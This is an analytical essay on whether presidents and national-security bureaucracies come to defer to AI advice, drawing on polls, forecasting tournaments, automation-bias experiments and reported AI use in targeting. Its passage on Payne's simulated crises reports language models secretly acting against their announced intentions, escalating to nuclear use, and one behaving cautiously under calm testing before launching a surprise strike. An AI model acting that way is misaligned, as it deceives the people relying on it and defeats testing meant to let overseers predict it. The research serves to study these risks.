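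Good results may not overcome this reluctance. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), participants who read about AI doing routine government work with clear benefits trusted the government more than those who read about people doing the work, but they still felt less in control. A Quinnipiac University poll (2026) found that most Americans would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate. If accuracy alone doesn't reassure people about medical scans, a president can't expect it to make them comfortable with an AI system deciding whether to go to war.

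### A decision that looks human

The safest approach for a leader who wants to stay popular is probably to use AI for information, make the decision personally and explain it without appealing to the AI's authority. Following the algorithm didn't protect the judge from blame, and the little extra blame came largely from people who thought the judge should have used more independent judgment. People also object less to AI that helps decision-makers than to AI that replaces them, although British attitudes and the reaction to Kristersson suggest that a leader may do better not to mention the help.

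Ozer and colleagues conclude that judges must be able to explain why an algorithm influenced them, beyond repeating its answer. Such an explanation is useful in court, where the defendant's lawyer can challenge it. It is a weaker safeguard with a president, because the AI system that recommended the escorts can also write a persuasive speech in favour of them.

Suppose two presidents both send the escorts. The first spends an evening going through the AI's analysis, rejects its account of the hostile navy's motives, decides on the escorts for other reasons and tells a reporter that the AI was helpful. The second reads only the recommendation, adopts it despite private doubts, chairs a two-hour National Security Council meeting and announces the decision from the Oval Office without mentioning AI. Voters would probably see the second president as more independent, even though only the second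 deferred to the AI.

Both presidents also satisfy the 79% of Americans who want a human to make the final decision on lethal force, because a human signed each order. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the public wants leaders to keep formal authority. An overloaded president can keep it while an AI system holds most of the real authority, and can truthfully tell voters that a human made every final decision.

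Public disapproval could make deference harder to detect by encouraging leaders to keep quiet about their use of AI. Journalists and opponents would then have fewer chances to ask whose judgment a decision reflects. A president who adopted an AI's recommendation about a blockade without understanding it might struggle to answer detailed questions. But the analysis would be classified, so journalists and opponents wouldn't know what to ask.

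## Does a record of being right bring deference?

Voters may dislike a leader who follows a machine, but a president might accept their disapproval if the machine kept being right. Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the hostile navy will fire on the escorts. An AI system answers correctly 90% of the time and the president 70%, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. Over 100 questions, they would do about this well:

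| | President right | President wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 63 | 27 |
| AI wrong | 7 | 3 |

They disagree on 34 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of those (79%). A president who knew these figures and had no other information should adopt the AI's answer every time, which would raise the number of correct answers from 70 to 90.

The president would then need strong evidence to override the AI, because when the two disagree, the odds are almost four to one against the president. A private message from the other side might be enough, but only if such messages turn up at least four times as often when the president is right as when the president is wrong. Feeling certain is weak evidence if the president feels nearly as certain when mistaken.

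The president and the AI would probably share some mistakes, since both depend on the same intelligence reports. If they were both wrong on six questions instead of three, they would disagree on only 28, and the AI would be right on 24 of those, or 86%. Shared mistakes therefore make the AI's disagreement a stronger sign that the president is wrong. They also make its agreement less reassuring, because the share of agreed answers that are wrong rises from about 5% to 8%.

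### Why five crises teach a president so little

A president doesn't know these percentages and has to infer them from experience. Few presidents face more than a handful of serious crises. A judge who is right 70% of the time has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of getting all of five crises right, while one who is right 90% of the time has a 59% chance. Five successes out of five therefore favour the stronger judge by only 3.5 to 1.

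If an AI could be either a strong judge that is right 90% of the time or a weaker one that is right 70% of the time, five correct calls out of five would make a president who started out thinking the two equally likely 78% confident that it was the stronger. A sceptic who started at 20% would end up slightly below 50%. With one mistake in the five, the record would slightly favour the weaker judge, which gets exactly four right with probability 0.36, compared with 0.33 for the stronger. The CIA's celebrated 1967 forecast was a single success, which on these figures favours the stronger judge by only 9 to 7.

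Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 12 correct answers in a row, or about 26 crises if the AI made mistakes at its usual rate. A short perfect record is also easy to find by trying several systems. If officials tried ten systems that were each right 70% of the time, independently, there would be an 84% chance that at least one got five out of five, and its maker would publicize that record.

The president can learn whether the AI's judgment is better than his own only when the two disagree, and five crises would produce one or two disagreements. The president has about a one-in-five chance of being right in the first. A leader who once overruled the experts and felt vindicated, as Reagan could have felt about Gorbachev, may need a lot of contrary evidence before deferring to anyone.

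### How good is the record in late 2026?

A government can test a system without waiting for crises by asking it hundreds of smaller questions and scoring the answers, as public forecasting tournaments do. AI has improved at these tournaments faster than even enthusiasts expected. In July, Alexander's essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that AI would match the best professionals in about six months, while noting that people in the field thought progress was faster. By late August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, according to de Neufville, who works with one of the competing companies. An AI later won the tournament.

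ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Some come from data series, such as share prices or counts of political violence. Others come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events, which have no data series to extrapolate from. AI has an advantage at looking up data, so the questions about one-off events are a better test of judgment. In July, ForecastBench reported that a system from the company Cassi had ranked above the superforecasters' median on those too. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, and its organisers adjust for the gap with a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

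Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone, although they do better in teams, and that many of the questions about events were about things like football goals and temperature records. It also suspects some systems of copying prediction market prices. When researchers showed these prices to an older model, GPT-4.5, its forecasts matched them almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.994. If a president asked an AI about a secret operation, there would be no market price for it to copy.

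The Metaculus tournament between professionals and bots avoids some of these objections, because the professionals are still competing and the organisers hide the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The score compares the probabilities each side gave to the actual outcome. The professionals' 20-point lead in mid-2025 means they typically gave the true outcome a probability about a fifth higher, such as 73% when the bots gave it 60%. The latest results show a lead of 0.26 points, which is the difference between 60.2% and 60%. Good Judgment cites the professionals' large margins at Metaculus as evidence for its side, but the 2026 results no longer support that.

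The choice of system still matters a great deal. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots, instead of the ten best, trailed the professionals by 12 points. A president therefore can't get a good forecast simply by averaging every system the agencies own.

On short-term questions with clear answers, AI has earned about as much trust as the best human forecasters. Nobody has published a comparable score for a president, so we don't know how realistic the gap between 90% and 70% is.

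### Accurate forecasts that almost nobody cited

American intelligence agencies have run something close to a test of whether accurate forecasts attract users. In 2010 they opened a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded contracts that paid out if an event happened. If a contract on North Korea testing a nuclear weapon traded at 60% of its payout, the price implied a 60% chance of a test. Staff traded for points instead of money, to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than the predictions in ordinary intelligence reports.

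The agencies' research arm, IARPA, also ran a forecasting competition from 2010 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, trained volunteers, put them in groups and gave more weight to those with the best records. Its forecasts were more accurate than the market's.

Hardly anyone used the forecasts from either the market or the competition. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) cites an estimate that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports mentioned the market's forecasts in all the time it ran. None of its interviewees knew of any attempt to put the competition's forecasts into a report. The National Intelligence Council took over the market for a while, then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders thought that running a permanent service was not their job. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

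To find out why, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, from regional analysts to a national security adviser. They sorted the answers into five explanations:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no career reason to use the forecasts, or no office was responsible for them | 60% |
| Decision-makers weren't interested in numerical probabilities | 56% |
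| People didn't know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The tools were hard to use | 8% |
| People distrusted methods they couldn't follow | 8% |

The order of the top three explanations means little, because the researchers had asked how to get future forecasting projects past the research stage, and they counted an answer towards an explanation if any one of the three researchers saw a connection. Even so, only two people (8%) gave an answer that counted towards opacity, so it's fairly clear that these professionals weren't thinking of it, though people often name it as the main obstacle to trusting AI.

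The failure was partly due to people not knowing the forecasters' record. One analyst assumed the forecasters were bored colleagues without real jobs. A better-known record might have persuaded that analyst, but it would have done less to persuade the officials who saw no use for the probabilities. One interviewee said that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%.

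A more accurate forecast often doesn't change a leader's decision. In the earlier example, a president who had promised nothing would send the escorts if the chance of success was above 50%, and one who had made a public promise would send them if it was above 15%. If the estimate moves from 20% to 40%, the first president still wouldn't send them and the second still would. A more accurate forecast helps only when it moves the estimate across the leader's threshold, and a strong public commitment puts that threshold far from most estimates.

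Some officials also had reason to fear the forecasts. The market gave junior and senior analysts' views equal standing and recorded how accurate they were. One interviewee thought mid-level officials would be apprehensive because the numbers "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate".

A president has the same reason to avoid keeping a record of who was right. In the opening example, a full tally of disagreements would show that the AI was right 27 times and the president 7 times, and any opponent who obtained it would quote it repeatedly. A leader can therefore value the AI's accuracy in private and still prefer that nobody keep a tally. Without one, though, the leader must again rely on memories of a few crises.

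AI removes some of the obstacles that the prediction market faced. It can explain its forecasts, and one interviewee said consumers of intelligence needed explanations. A president can also ask for a forecast without waiting for an agency to set up a programme. Interviewees thought that one senior champion could have changed the outcome for the market, for example by getting some of its forecasts into the President's Daily Brief. Trump's reported enthusiasm for Grok suggests that AI may attract such champions more easily than a market that traded in points did. But that enthusiasm followed a long conversation, and nobody has said that he looked at Grok's record first.

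Sixty percent of those interviewed favoured requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. The explanation would then be available to anyone who later wanted to criticise the decision. Opponents worried that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality.

### What West Point cadets did with good and bad advice

People may respond differently to a reliable adviser once they are using it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries. All the civilians were 25 or younger and had attended university.

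Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. An adviser, either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an answer that might be right or wrong, and participants could change their own. Some participants read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, while others read that its testing was still under way.

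In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both groups failed to switch to a correct answer at almost the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias but no less prone to algorithm aversion.

The second conclusion is doubtful. The paper describes these as rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but it counts 516 of them for the cadets, and the 236 cadets would have played only about 524 easy rounds with AI advice in total. The figures therefore seem to include rounds where the AI agreed with the participant. Most of the 44% probably already had the right answer, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people reject good advice. The first conclusion is better supported. In a statistical model limited to rounds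 with wrong advice, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

The response to the adviser's reputation is more relevant to leaders. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they believed the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they believed it hadn't. Whether the adviser was human made almost no difference to them. The young civilians switched about equally often whatever they read about testing. So a claim of proven reliability brought more deference only from the cadets, whose training had taught them to look for it.

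Training may not be the whole reason. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians only 52%, little better than guessing, and people who are good at a task need less advice. The civilians also took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took part in 2025. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training made the difference.

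The civilians came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) found that the respondents with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little experience were the most likely to rely on it too much, and those with the most were better balanced. A president who has used a chatbot only a few times may well be in the group most likely to over-rely on AI. A president also has a harder task than the cadets, who could check the advice by looking at the wing again.

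### How a better system can produce more unnoticed mistakes

Accuracy can make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people followed bad advice from automation more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

This is partly because checking becomes less rewarding as errors become rarer. Suppose staff need a day to check one recommendation properly. They find a mistake about every ten days if the system is wrong one time in ten, but can work for months without finding any if it is wrong one time in a hundred. Someone will eventually ask whether the checking is worth the time.

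Suppose that careful checking catches 80% of the mistakes. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, 2% of all its recommendations are mistakes that reach the president. If an improved system is wrong only 3% of the time but the staff stop checking it, 3% get through, so the president receives 50% more mistakes from a much better system. Automation bias begins when people relax more than the improvement justifies, as the staff did here. If the error rate had fallen to 1%, giving up the checks would have been reasonable, at least if all mistakes were equally serious.

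Militaries have made deadly mistakes by trusting automated systems too little and by trusting them too much. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. In 2003 errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

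A president is unlikely to consult AI about war often enough to form a habit of deferring to it, but the staff who prepare the president's papers use it every day. A good record may therefore produce deference mainly among staff whom the president never watches at work.

### What would have happened otherwise?

Even a president who carefully tracked the AI's accuracy could not check all of its advice. If the AI warns that the escorts will come under fire and the president keeps them in port, nobody will ever learn whether the warning was right. If the AI advises against acting in half of all crises and the president always listens, five crises will test its advice only two or three times. A correct warning can even look like a mistake, as when the AI predicts an attack and the enemy calls it off because the president sent reinforcements.

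Forecasting tournaments mostly avoid this problem by asking about events that the forecast doesn't affect. But leaders need conditional forecasts, and AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago. Experts there told Alexander that AI had probably improved but was still behind top superforecasters.

A conditional forecast can also be accurate and still mislead. Suppose presidents usually send escorts when the other side already looks ready to back down. Escorted convoys would then rarely come under fire, and an AI could correctly predict a low risk of shooting if the president sends escorts. But the risk would be low partly because of when presidents choose to send them, so it should not reassure a president whose enemy is ready to fight.

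The Institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can repeatedly reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. This could show how much worse AI is at judging the effects of a decision than at predicting events, but not how good it is at judging a real navy, whose captains may have orders that no outsider has seen.

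### Good forecasters with different preferences

Two systems can give the escorts the same 60% chance of success and still make different recommendations about whether to send them. A record of accurate forecasts is therefore no evidence that a system's recommendations suit the president.

*AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, a 2025 benchmark from the Washington think tank CSIS, was an early attempt to measure such differences. Researchers gave several language models 400 scenarios and collected more than 60,000 questions and answers. Some models recommended escalation much more readily than others. All of them were more likely to recommend it to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China, which CSIS attributes to the material the models learned from. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the rankings are out of date, but a president who switches suppliers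 could still get more hawkish advice without anyone having decided on a more hawkish policy.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was changed knew.

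| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although it had already chosen very aggressive actions on those turns. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. Eight of the available actions involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly.

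Claude was the best at predicting its opponents, with an average error of 85 points on a scale where all-out war was 1,000. It also used tactical nuclear weapons in more games than either of the other two models. This shows that skill at forecasting doesn't guarantee restraint, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

GPT-5.2's behaviour is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on track records. In games without a deadline, it was cautious, lost every match against the other models and used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its matches. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack based on GPT-5.2's record. GPT-5.2 then launched a large nuclear strike. A president who had tested the model on calm problems with no deadline might have been equally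 surprised by its advice just before an ultimatum expired.

But the models were playing leaders, and a model asked for advice might behave differently. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Every game ended with a winner, which may have made concessions look pointless. Governments can also buy newer models, and researchers have begun testing AI on a wider range of problems. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. Even so, a government that wants to know how a system will advise it in a crisis should test the system under deadlines and in scenarios where its side is losing, as well as on forecasting events such as next month's election.

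### Does cheap prediction make human judgment more valuable?

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that a decision needs both a prediction of what will happen and a judgment about what matters. AI makes predictions easier to get. When one of two things that people use together becomes easier to get, the other usually becomes more valuable, so human judgment should matter more as AI improves. This is a reason to expect leaders to remain important however good the forecasts become.

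The blockade shows how this could work. A successful escort mission counts as +1, and the president hasn't decided whether a failed one counts as −1 or −3. In the first case, the escorts should sail if the chance of success is above 50%, and in the second if it is above 75%. A president who knows only that such missions succeed 80% of the time would send them either way and doesn't need to decide how bad a failure would be. If AI analysis shows that this particular mission has a 60% chance, the decision depends on that judgment, which no forecast can make for the president.

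Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote about an earlier kind of AI that needed plenty of good data and clear goals. They expected it to do well in areas like logistics and badly in strategy, where data are scarce and people disagree about the aims. They now look too pessimistic about data, since AI matches expert forecasters on many one-off political events, though their view holds up better for conditional forecasts.

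Prediction and judgment have also become harder to separate. The systems that Goldfarb and Lindsay had in mind produced a probability and left the judgment to people. A chatbot will, in one answer, give the 60%, estimate how bad a failed mission would be and recommend keeping the ships in port. The models in Payne's games weighed territory, reputation and lives, though no one had told them exactly how much each was worth. AI can now produce a kind of judgment as easily as a prediction, but no tournament can show whether it is the judgment that a particular president, or the president's voters, would want.

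A president could ask the AI only for the probability of failure and personally decide how much a failure would matter. The AI's forecasting record could justify deferring to it on the first question while the president used independent judgment on the second. But making that judgment would take time and require the president to face an unpleasant choice, when the system would already have supplied a recommendation.

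## Do bureaucracies push leaders towards AI, or push leaders to use it against them?

Bureaucracies could make leaders rely more on AI in two ways. First, officials usually use an AI system before the president does, so the president may never get to choose between asking it for a probability and asking it for a recommendation. By the time a paper reaches the Oval Office, officials may have used AI to sort the reports behind it and to drop some of the options. Second, a president who distrusts those officials can consult AI without them.

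### Why agencies adopt AI

Agencies have their own reasons, such as speed, for adopting AI, whatever a president thinks of its advice. In the summer of 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe argued that the agency had to move fast because no approach to new technology is free of risk (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

Money gives officials another motive to promote AI. In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, decided to make the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the 2027 budget request for Maven and a companion system at $2.3 billion. Officials who run a programme of that size have good reason to show that people use it.

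Agencies are also under orders to adopt AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". It blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and replaces a Biden-era memorandum. Agencies had 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they could quickly bring in models from several companies, and officials had the same deadline to submit standard methods for testing the models.

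Trump didn't agree to defer to AI by signing the memorandum. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for ensuring that AI is used lawfully, and the memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which excludes machines. But the public text doesn't require anyone to tell the president that AI wrote an assessment or eliminated an option. Such a rule could appear in the classified annex or in the AI governance policy that the memorandum ordered.

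The memorandum also gives officials who use AI some protection from criticism, because they are carrying out the president's policy. Officials who decline to use it may have to explain why. A president can therefore push agencies to use AI and then receive advice that draws on it, without having decided how much weight to give the AI's analysis.

### A thousand targets in a day

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage that nobody had time to watch. The software company Palantir has since helped turn it into a platform that combines satellite images, radar, intercepted communications and other sources on one map. The version for American forces in the Middle East drew on 179 sources in 2024. Maven marks possible targets and ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit each one. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, users compare these weapons by time to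 strike, distance and fuel, then order the strike from the same screen. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that commanders have been able to use Anthropic's Claude within Maven to rank targets by strategic importance and draw up new lists within minutes of a strike.

American forces used Maven to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, which began on 28 February. CSIS says that is ten times what was possible before. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

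President Johnson reviewed bombing targets in North Vietnam at his Tuesday lunches. A president who spent one minute on each of the roughly 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran would have needed almost 17 hours. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the president's chance of being informed about any particular target was close to zero, so the real authority over it lay elsewhere. Presidents probably shouldn't choose targets anyway, but the officers who do may not have had much time either. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven matched the best targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, while the 2003 team had more than 2,000. If 20 people working 12-hour shifts had to approve 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time, though the staff in the Iran war was presumably larger.

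CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, supports this by recalling that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data. Commanders can use the hours saved to examine each target more closely or to find more targets, and the numbers from Iran suggest they did a lot of the latter. Defense One (2026) warned in March that the Pentagon's hurry could overwhelm its planners' ability to validate the data.

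On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Klare puts it above 170. The building had once belonged to a military base, and nobody had updated the intelligence maps. Sources disagree about whether AI contributed. Klare describes a preliminary military assessment that the school was put on an AI-generated list without adequate supervision, but officials told the *New York Times* that human error was the more likely cause. Both explanations could be true, because software can carry a human mistake, such as an outdated map, into a strike plan before anyone checks it.

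Maven's larger effect on the president's decisions may have come from making targets and strikes easy to count. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that such systems produce as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The administration repeatedly declared victory, and by July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. American leaders made a similar mistake without AI when they used body counts in Vietnam. But AI can supply an impressive number every morning, and a president who reads it will naturally ask how to raise it.

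Ranking can also hide options. Suppose the staff in the blockade example start with 12 possible responses, rank them with software that scores speed and military risk, and send the president the top three. If the option the president would prefer is equally likely to be any of the 12, there is a 75% chance that the president never sees it. An offer of talks has no flight time or fuel requirement, so a system built to compare strikes might not list it. The president would still make the final choice and would have no recommendation to override.

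### How an AI error reaches a commander

The CIA expects AI to become part of nearly everything its analysts write. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, says the planned AI "co-workers" will be in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years (Semafor). The co-workers will also check drafts against the agency's professional standards, according to Defense One (2026), and Ellis expects the agency to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade.

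Some intelligence officers also want to change the order of the work. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, proposes teams of people and machines that collect, analyse and distribute intelligence at the same time instead of in stages. This would be faster, but stages give reviewers a chance to stop a bad report before it leaves the agency.

An incident from the spring of 2026 shows why that chance is worth keeping. During the Iran war, the American military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and began planning to act (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo (The Straits Times, 2026, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*). Officials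 found the mistake shortly before the planned operation (Mehta, 2026, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*).

The story rests on four anonymous sources and doesn't establish how much of the error came from the AI rather than the analyst. The checks also worked in the end. Still, officers came close to boarding a Chinese ship, which could have started a crisis with another nuclear power. To them the report was simply American intelligence, so they weren't consciously deferring to AI. The report would have looked the same to the president if the plan had been sent up for approval.

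Agencies can catch such mistakes by comparing separate sources, but this may become harder as shared systems replace separate ones. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) cites the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Suppose two offices each misidentify 5% of cargoes and make unrelated mistakes. They would both be wrong about the same ship in only one case in 400. If both relied on one shared system with the same error rate, they would both be wrong in one case in 20, and their agreement would make the mistake look confirmed. The older systems probably shared some sources too, so the real increase in shared errors would be smaller.

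### What makes senior officers trust AI?

Officers don't accept AI automatically. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, describes an experiment from October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where many future generals and admirals study. They imagined a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology against an equally matched enemy. Each officer read nine scenarios that randomly varied nine features of the technology and its results, and rated their trust in it after each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes had the following average effects:

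| Change in the scenario | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| Highest precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with people | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths mattered far more to the officers than anything else. They also preferred shared control to both full autonomy and manual operation. One wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". Their preferences did not clearly depend on which other countries had adopted the technology.

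Officers who wanted Congress to approve the use of AI trusted it more, though the evidence for this was weak. Lushenko suggests approval from politicians could shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. If so, officers may want politicians' approval for the same reason politicians want officers' analysis, which is to protect themselves from blame.

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenarios described a technology in use on the battlefield, not a system advising a president on whether to fight. Before giving their ratings, the officers also read how many people had died and how much the technology had helped, which nobody knows when a recommendation arrives. They answered less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, so attitudes may have changed since then.

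If officers are more relaxed about AI when it collects intelligence than when it kills people, they will probably check it least at the early stages, where its output determines what everyone else sees. A president who relies on the military's caution about AI would then be poorly protected against errors in the intelligence.

### Analysts defend their role

Agencies also have a reason to limit AI, because a president who can get a good assessment from a machine needs them less. Martin argues that intelligence is sense-making that a leader delegates. On that view, a president who asks Grok about Venezuela has delegated some of it to a company instead of an intelligence service. Analysts resisted the classified prediction market partly because it threatened their standing, and a chatbot that the president uses is a bigger threat than a market that few people read.

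*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026) defends analysts by arguing that AI cannot think. Part of its evidence is a language model's own answer that it can't generate new knowledge. This is weak evidence because a model's description of itself reflects its training, and the claim is hard to reconcile with AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics. Pfaff's better argument is that analysts' work includes bringing out dissent and choosing between competing interpretations. When several agencies write an estimate, those that disagree can say so in the text. A president who reads one model's fluent answer doesn't learn that another analyst or model would have reached a different conclusion.

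Ellis's position is that AI will draft the key judgments but won't do the thinking. This suits an agency that wants both AI's speed and credit for the analysis, because AI can contribute to work that still carries the agency's name. The analysts' defence of their role may therefore not keep AI out of a president's briefings, but it could easily make AI's contribution harder for the president to notice.

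### Leaders who go round their officials

McNamara used his own analysts to bypass the generals, and a president could use AI in the same way with a much smaller staff. This would appeal most to a president who thinks officials are slanting their reports.

In February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered the CIA to retract or substantially revise 19 reports. The CIA (2026) said they had failed to be "independent of political consideration". A presidential advisory board had chosen them from hundreds the agency had produced over ten years, and an internal review led by Ellis agreed. The administration presents this as restoring objectivity, but critics say the administration itself is putting pressure on analysts. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that firings and the loss of security clearances are teaching intelligence officers to keep quiet.

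Both sides could be right about some of the reports. It took a board to examine a few hundred of them after publication. Once AI checks every draft against the agency's standards, whoever interprets those standards will be able to screen everything for bias before it is published. A director could use that power to catch slanted work or to suppress unwelcome conclusions, and the president would see only the drafts that passed.

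In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), the political scientist Tyler Jost finds that how leaders organise advice largely explains why they start crises that go badly for them. He draws on a data set covering many countries and on cases from China, India, Pakistan and the United States. In an *integrated* system, the military, diplomats and intelligence officers all have access to the leader and see each other's information, so they can correct each other's mistakes. In a *siloed* system, they report to the leader but can't share information with each other. In a *fragmented* system, they have little access to the leader. Integrated systems give leaders the best information, but well-informed officials who talk to each other are also better able to resist or punish the leader. Leaders who fear this choose one of the other systems and miscalculate more often.

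Mao Zedong's China is one of Jost's cases. By 1969 the Cultural Revolution had wrecked the foreign ministry and much of the rest of the government. Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island that March, apparently as a limited warning. The Soviet Union responded with heavier force and hints of a nuclear strike, and China's leaders spent the autumn preparing for a war they hadn't wanted.

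AI looks like a way for leaders to avoid choosing between being well informed and being safe from their own officials, because it could inform a leader who has shut the officials out. It would probably help some leaders and harm others. Suppose a leader counts losing a crisis as a loss of 30 and losing power as a loss of 100. With officials fully involved, the leader loses 20% of crises, but the officials may also remove the leader from power. Without them, the leader loses 40% of crises. AI lowers that 40% to 25%, but it lowers the 20% only to 18%, because the officials already know most of what it would add.

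| Who advises the leader | Crises lost | Expected cost if officials are a 3% threat | Expected cost if officials are a 10% threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 20% | 9 | 16 |
| Officials with AI | 18% | 8.4 | 15.4 |
| Nobody | 40% | 12 | 12 |
| AI alone | 25% | 7.5 | 7.5 |

In an invented example, a leader who puts the threat from officials at 10% would shut them out even without AI, and AI cuts the share of crises this leader loses from 40% to 25%. A leader who puts the threat at 3% would have kept the officials before AI existed, but now prefers to consult AI alone and loses 25% of crises instead of 20%. A useful technology could thus lead to more miscalculation in countries where leaders used to tolerate their bureaucracies.

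AI alone may also do worse than 25%. It can replace some of the people who interpret reports, but not the diplomats and agents who gather much of the information. If Curlee is right that officers are learning to stay silent, some of what they know will never enter any system the president consults.

Leaders sometimes succeed by bypassing their officials. President Nixon arranged his opening to China in 1971 through Henry Kissinger and did not tell his secretary of state until Kissinger was on his way to Beijing. But Nixon knew what he wanted and mainly needed secrecy, whereas a leader who is unsure what another country will do needs people who will point out mistakes.

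### An adviser that can't be bribed

Leaders also worry that a capable adviser will turn against them. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In their model, a dictator hires a vizier, or chief adviser, and a rival may later offer the vizier a reward for joining a plot. An able vizier is more dangerous because he is better at judging which plots would succeed. Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators, especially weak ones, will choose loyal but mediocre viziers.

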